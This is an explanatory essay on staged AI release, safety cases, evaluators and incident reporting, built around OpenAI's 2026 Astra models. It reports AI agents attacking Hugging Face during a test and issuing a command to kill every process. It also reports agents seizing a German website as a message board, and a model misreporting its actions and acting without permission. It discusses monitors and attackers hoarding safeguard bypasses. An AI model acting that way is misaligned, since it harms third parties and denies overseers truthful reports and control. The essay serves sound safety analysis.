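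OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each action can look harmless on its own. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model could kill on its machine. Its low rating was partly a matter of luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

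Pausing access also didn't undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite the model's method. The spread of a faster way to train a small language model is harmless, but a working attack on hospital software would spread just as easily.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. The agents did the damage during a test, before any stage of release had begun, so a staged process has to start with testing. By November, OpenAI had divided its process into research, internal use and external use, with a safety review between stages. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, and more on the model's good behaviour as access widens.

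### Choosing the next action in advance

Observation helps only if somebody acts on it. In 2013 the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a planning method called *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, illustrated with water management in the Rhine delta. Planners choose an action to take now, a signal to watch, and the action they will take when the signal reaches a set value. They also work out when each action will stop being good enough and which later actions it would still allow.

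Suppose a dike can cope with a sea-level rise of 50 centimetres, and a storm barrier takes 15 years to build. If the sea could rise by one centimetre a year, planners have to start building by the time it has risen 35 centimetres. If it could rise by two centimetres a year, they have to start by 20. They need to know how fast the sea could rise during construction, but not when it will reach either level.

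AI developers' "if-then commitments" have the same form: a capability threshold is the signal, and adding safeguards or halting is the next action. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability. For "Critical" capability, it must also have them during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies also set conditions for halting, and usually call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

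Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends such commitments as first versions that a company can try, find fault with and improve. He thinks critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about whether companies keep revising their policies and resolve their open questions. This approach makes sense while mistakes do little harm. But a company can also use a revision to weaken a promise, so counting revisions is of little use without checking what they changed.

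A commitment should also allow for delay, as the dike planners do. If *L* is the level at which the safeguards must be ready, *g* the fastest plausible growth per month, *t*<sub>test</sub> the months between tests, *t*<sub>response</sub> the months needed to respond and *e* the measurement error, the signal should be set at:

$$\text{signal} = L - g\,(t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{response}}) - e$$

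Suppose the flaw-finding model must have its safeguards by the time it can exploit 50 of the 100 test programs. The developer tests every two months and needs a month to install the safeguards, so the score could rise for three months after a test before they are in place. If the score could rise by five points a month, and bad luck could make any one result eight points too low, the signal to start installing the safeguards should be a score of 50 − 5 × 3 − 8, or 27. If the score could rise by ten points a month, the signal would have to be 12, which even a harmless model might reach. Testing every two weeks would bring the signal back up to 27.

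METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers with less advanced models, includes early signals of this kind, with cheap preliminary tests and "pre-hazard" thresholds. OpenAI also acted early on its Astra model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that the model met the Critical threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion, the paused work could have continued under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks.

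According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, which means an hour can pass before anyone pauses the activity. That is far too long if a model acting by itself is wiping files, so some responses have to be automatic.

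### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a staged release of one ability rather than the whole model. OpenAI planned to make the model generally available soon, but to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. It would then expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive use. This resembles the restricted release in the flaw-finding example.

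Other users get a version with stronger refusals. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past the refusals within about eight attempts. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that look for misuse, stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, and monitors that can stop a task automatically. It expects these safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at first than it ultimately wants. Starting with strict safeguards and relaxing them later is sensible, because a developer can't take back an attack that the model has already helped to write.

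*Path to Astra* gives the order of the stages but doesn't specify which results would delay the next one, although the pathways method would require this. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to proceed to the next stage. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

Still, OpenAI did hold back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems, who explained that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking the user for permission. A good result for one model therefore couldn't replace testing its successor.

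### Arguments that can expire

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Older safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

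A safety case for restricted release of the flaw-finding model might assume that only the 40 vetted firms have access, that the monitors catch most misuse, that the developer can cut off a firm within an hour, and that no existing tool can turn the firms' reports into working attacks. If somebody builds such a tool, the safety case no longer holds, even though the model hasn't changed, and the developer has to restrict access further or write a new safety case. The developer can therefore use the list of assumptions to decide what to monitor.

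On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

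The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only this training, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. Developers should track whether a model recognises tests, set limits beyond which work cannot proceed, and store records of what agents do where nobody can edit them. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models. Otherwise, a developer could delete the model but leave its influence in the models it had helped to train.

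Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if it failed. That would give developers more signals before the first serious harm, which releasing in stages can't provide on its own.

Even a careful safety case can justify only limited confidence. Suppose an argument needs ten assumptions, each 95% likely to hold. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%. If they aren't, it could be from 50% to 95%. Now suppose the chance of a severe incident is 0.1% when every assumption holds and 5% when at least one fails. In the independent case, the overall chance is about 2%, nearly all of it from cases where an assumption fails. Ord and colleagues proposed correcting any risk calculation in this way.

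Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants developers to agree on how to "red-team" safety cases, which means attacking the arguments to find weak points. This should help with mistakes that another expert can see, but less with an assumption that the whole industry shares.

### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Developers have an interest in finding that their own assumptions still hold. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of employee-level access.

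Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether models tried to do so during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

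The timetable may be a bigger problem. OpenAI had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 within weeks, so a four-month review could easily describe models the company has already replaced.

Incident reports let companies learn from one another's failures. Suppose five companies' models share a fault that appears once in ten million uses, and each company has six million uses in its first stage. Each company has a 45% chance of seeing the fault, but across all 30 million uses there is a 95% chance that at least one of them sees it. The other companies benefit only if the one that sees the fault reports it promptly. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board, and that company officials kept this quiet for weeks after they learned of it.

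On 9 September OpenAI asked the US Congress for mandatory rules on incident reporting, testing standards and independent assessment. The request also included evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The same day, California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for third-party evaluations and audits.

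Legislators can work in steps too. According to *Trust but Verify*, they may lock in a bad policy if they make a rule too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they make it too late. California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Whether it does depends largely on how officials sort the incident reports they receive, because a government can leave a warning unread as easily as a company can.

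### Preparing for harm of an unknown kind

Some preparations work whatever the cause of the harm. A group of hospitals that keeps offline backups and practises working on paper can keep running for a week without computers. Suppose an outage costs the group $10 million a day, and preparation shortens it from 14 days to 3, saving $110 million. If the preparation costs $5 million a year, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of an outage from any cause is above about 4.5%. The hospitals can estimate this chance from past outages without listing the causes. Being able to recover quickly helps much less with deaths, which nobody can reverse.

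Legal liability doesn't require a list of harms in advance either, because a court decides afterwards who has to pay. But a company can't pay more than it has. A 1% chance of an attack that causes $5 billion in damage is an expected loss of $50 million. A developer with $1 billion in assets would bear only $10 million of that, so it would have no financial reason to spend $20 million on preventing the attack, even though society would gain from it. Similarly, Mowshowitz would tolerate some expected damage from experiments if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but he treats unbounded damage as a very different matter.

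Insurance could raise the amount available to victims, and insurers could charge careless developers more. However, the lack of loss data that CSIS described makes AI risks hard to price, and some insurers have begun to exclude them from ordinary policies. A broad exclusion can leave a company uninsured for an AI system's mistake that its policy would have covered if an employee had made it.

Insurers also have reason to fear losses that happen at the same time. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, it will seldom pay more than $125 million. But if all the customers use the same AI model and one fault would affect them all, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. It can exclude that loss from its policies, but then the customers bear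 it.

Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer, which includes insurance, from their account of risk mitigation because it doesn't itself reduce harm. They are right unless a policy's price or conditions make people more careful.

### Where steps work badly

A developer can't undo publishing a model's weights. It can delay publication, for instance by first running the model on its own service for six months. But it would learn little in that time about what people will do with altered copies that no longer refuse anything.

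OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Monitoring a released system and withdrawing it if problems appear works worst for instantaneous or irremediable harms, so the company is right to demand safeguards before release. But a harm that nobody has thought of can't meet the first two criteria, and a limited release is one of the few protections available against it.

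Some harms appear only at large scale. Suppose an accident happens only when two particular kinds of agent meet. A release stage with 1% of the users has about 0.01% of the possible pairs. If full release would lead to 100 such accidents a year, a year at the 1% stage would have about a 1% chance of producing one.

An attacker who finds a way around the safeguards during a small, closely watched stage also has a good reason to save it until the model is widely available. Suppose the assessors think there is a 50% chance that somebody has such a method, and a 20% chance that this person would use it early and be noticed. If they notice no attack in the first stage, they should lower their 50% estimate only to about 44%. The developer therefore can't relax its monitoring just because nobody noticed an attack in the early stages.

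Each stage also takes time, and a competitor can get ahead by skipping it. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it proposed common limits on 30 November. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the idea a week earlier, but he named neither a first limit nor a date, as *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes. Until developers agree on both, a company that completes each stage still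 loses time to competitors that skip stages.

The remaining difficulty is the speed of AI progress. OpenAI has to consider updating its EU reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that the company must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. This second requirement matters more when progress is fast, because an ability that doubled every four months would grow almost threefold between half-yearly reviews.

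A developer could instead hold a review each time the ability grew by a quarter. That would mean a review about every 39 days if the ability doubled every four months, and about every ten days if it doubled every month. At the faster rate, a developer whose reviews took two weeks would have to slow its training to let the reviewers keep up. Pachocki warns that as soon as 2027, AI could speed up its own development faster than researchers improve their ability to monitor it.
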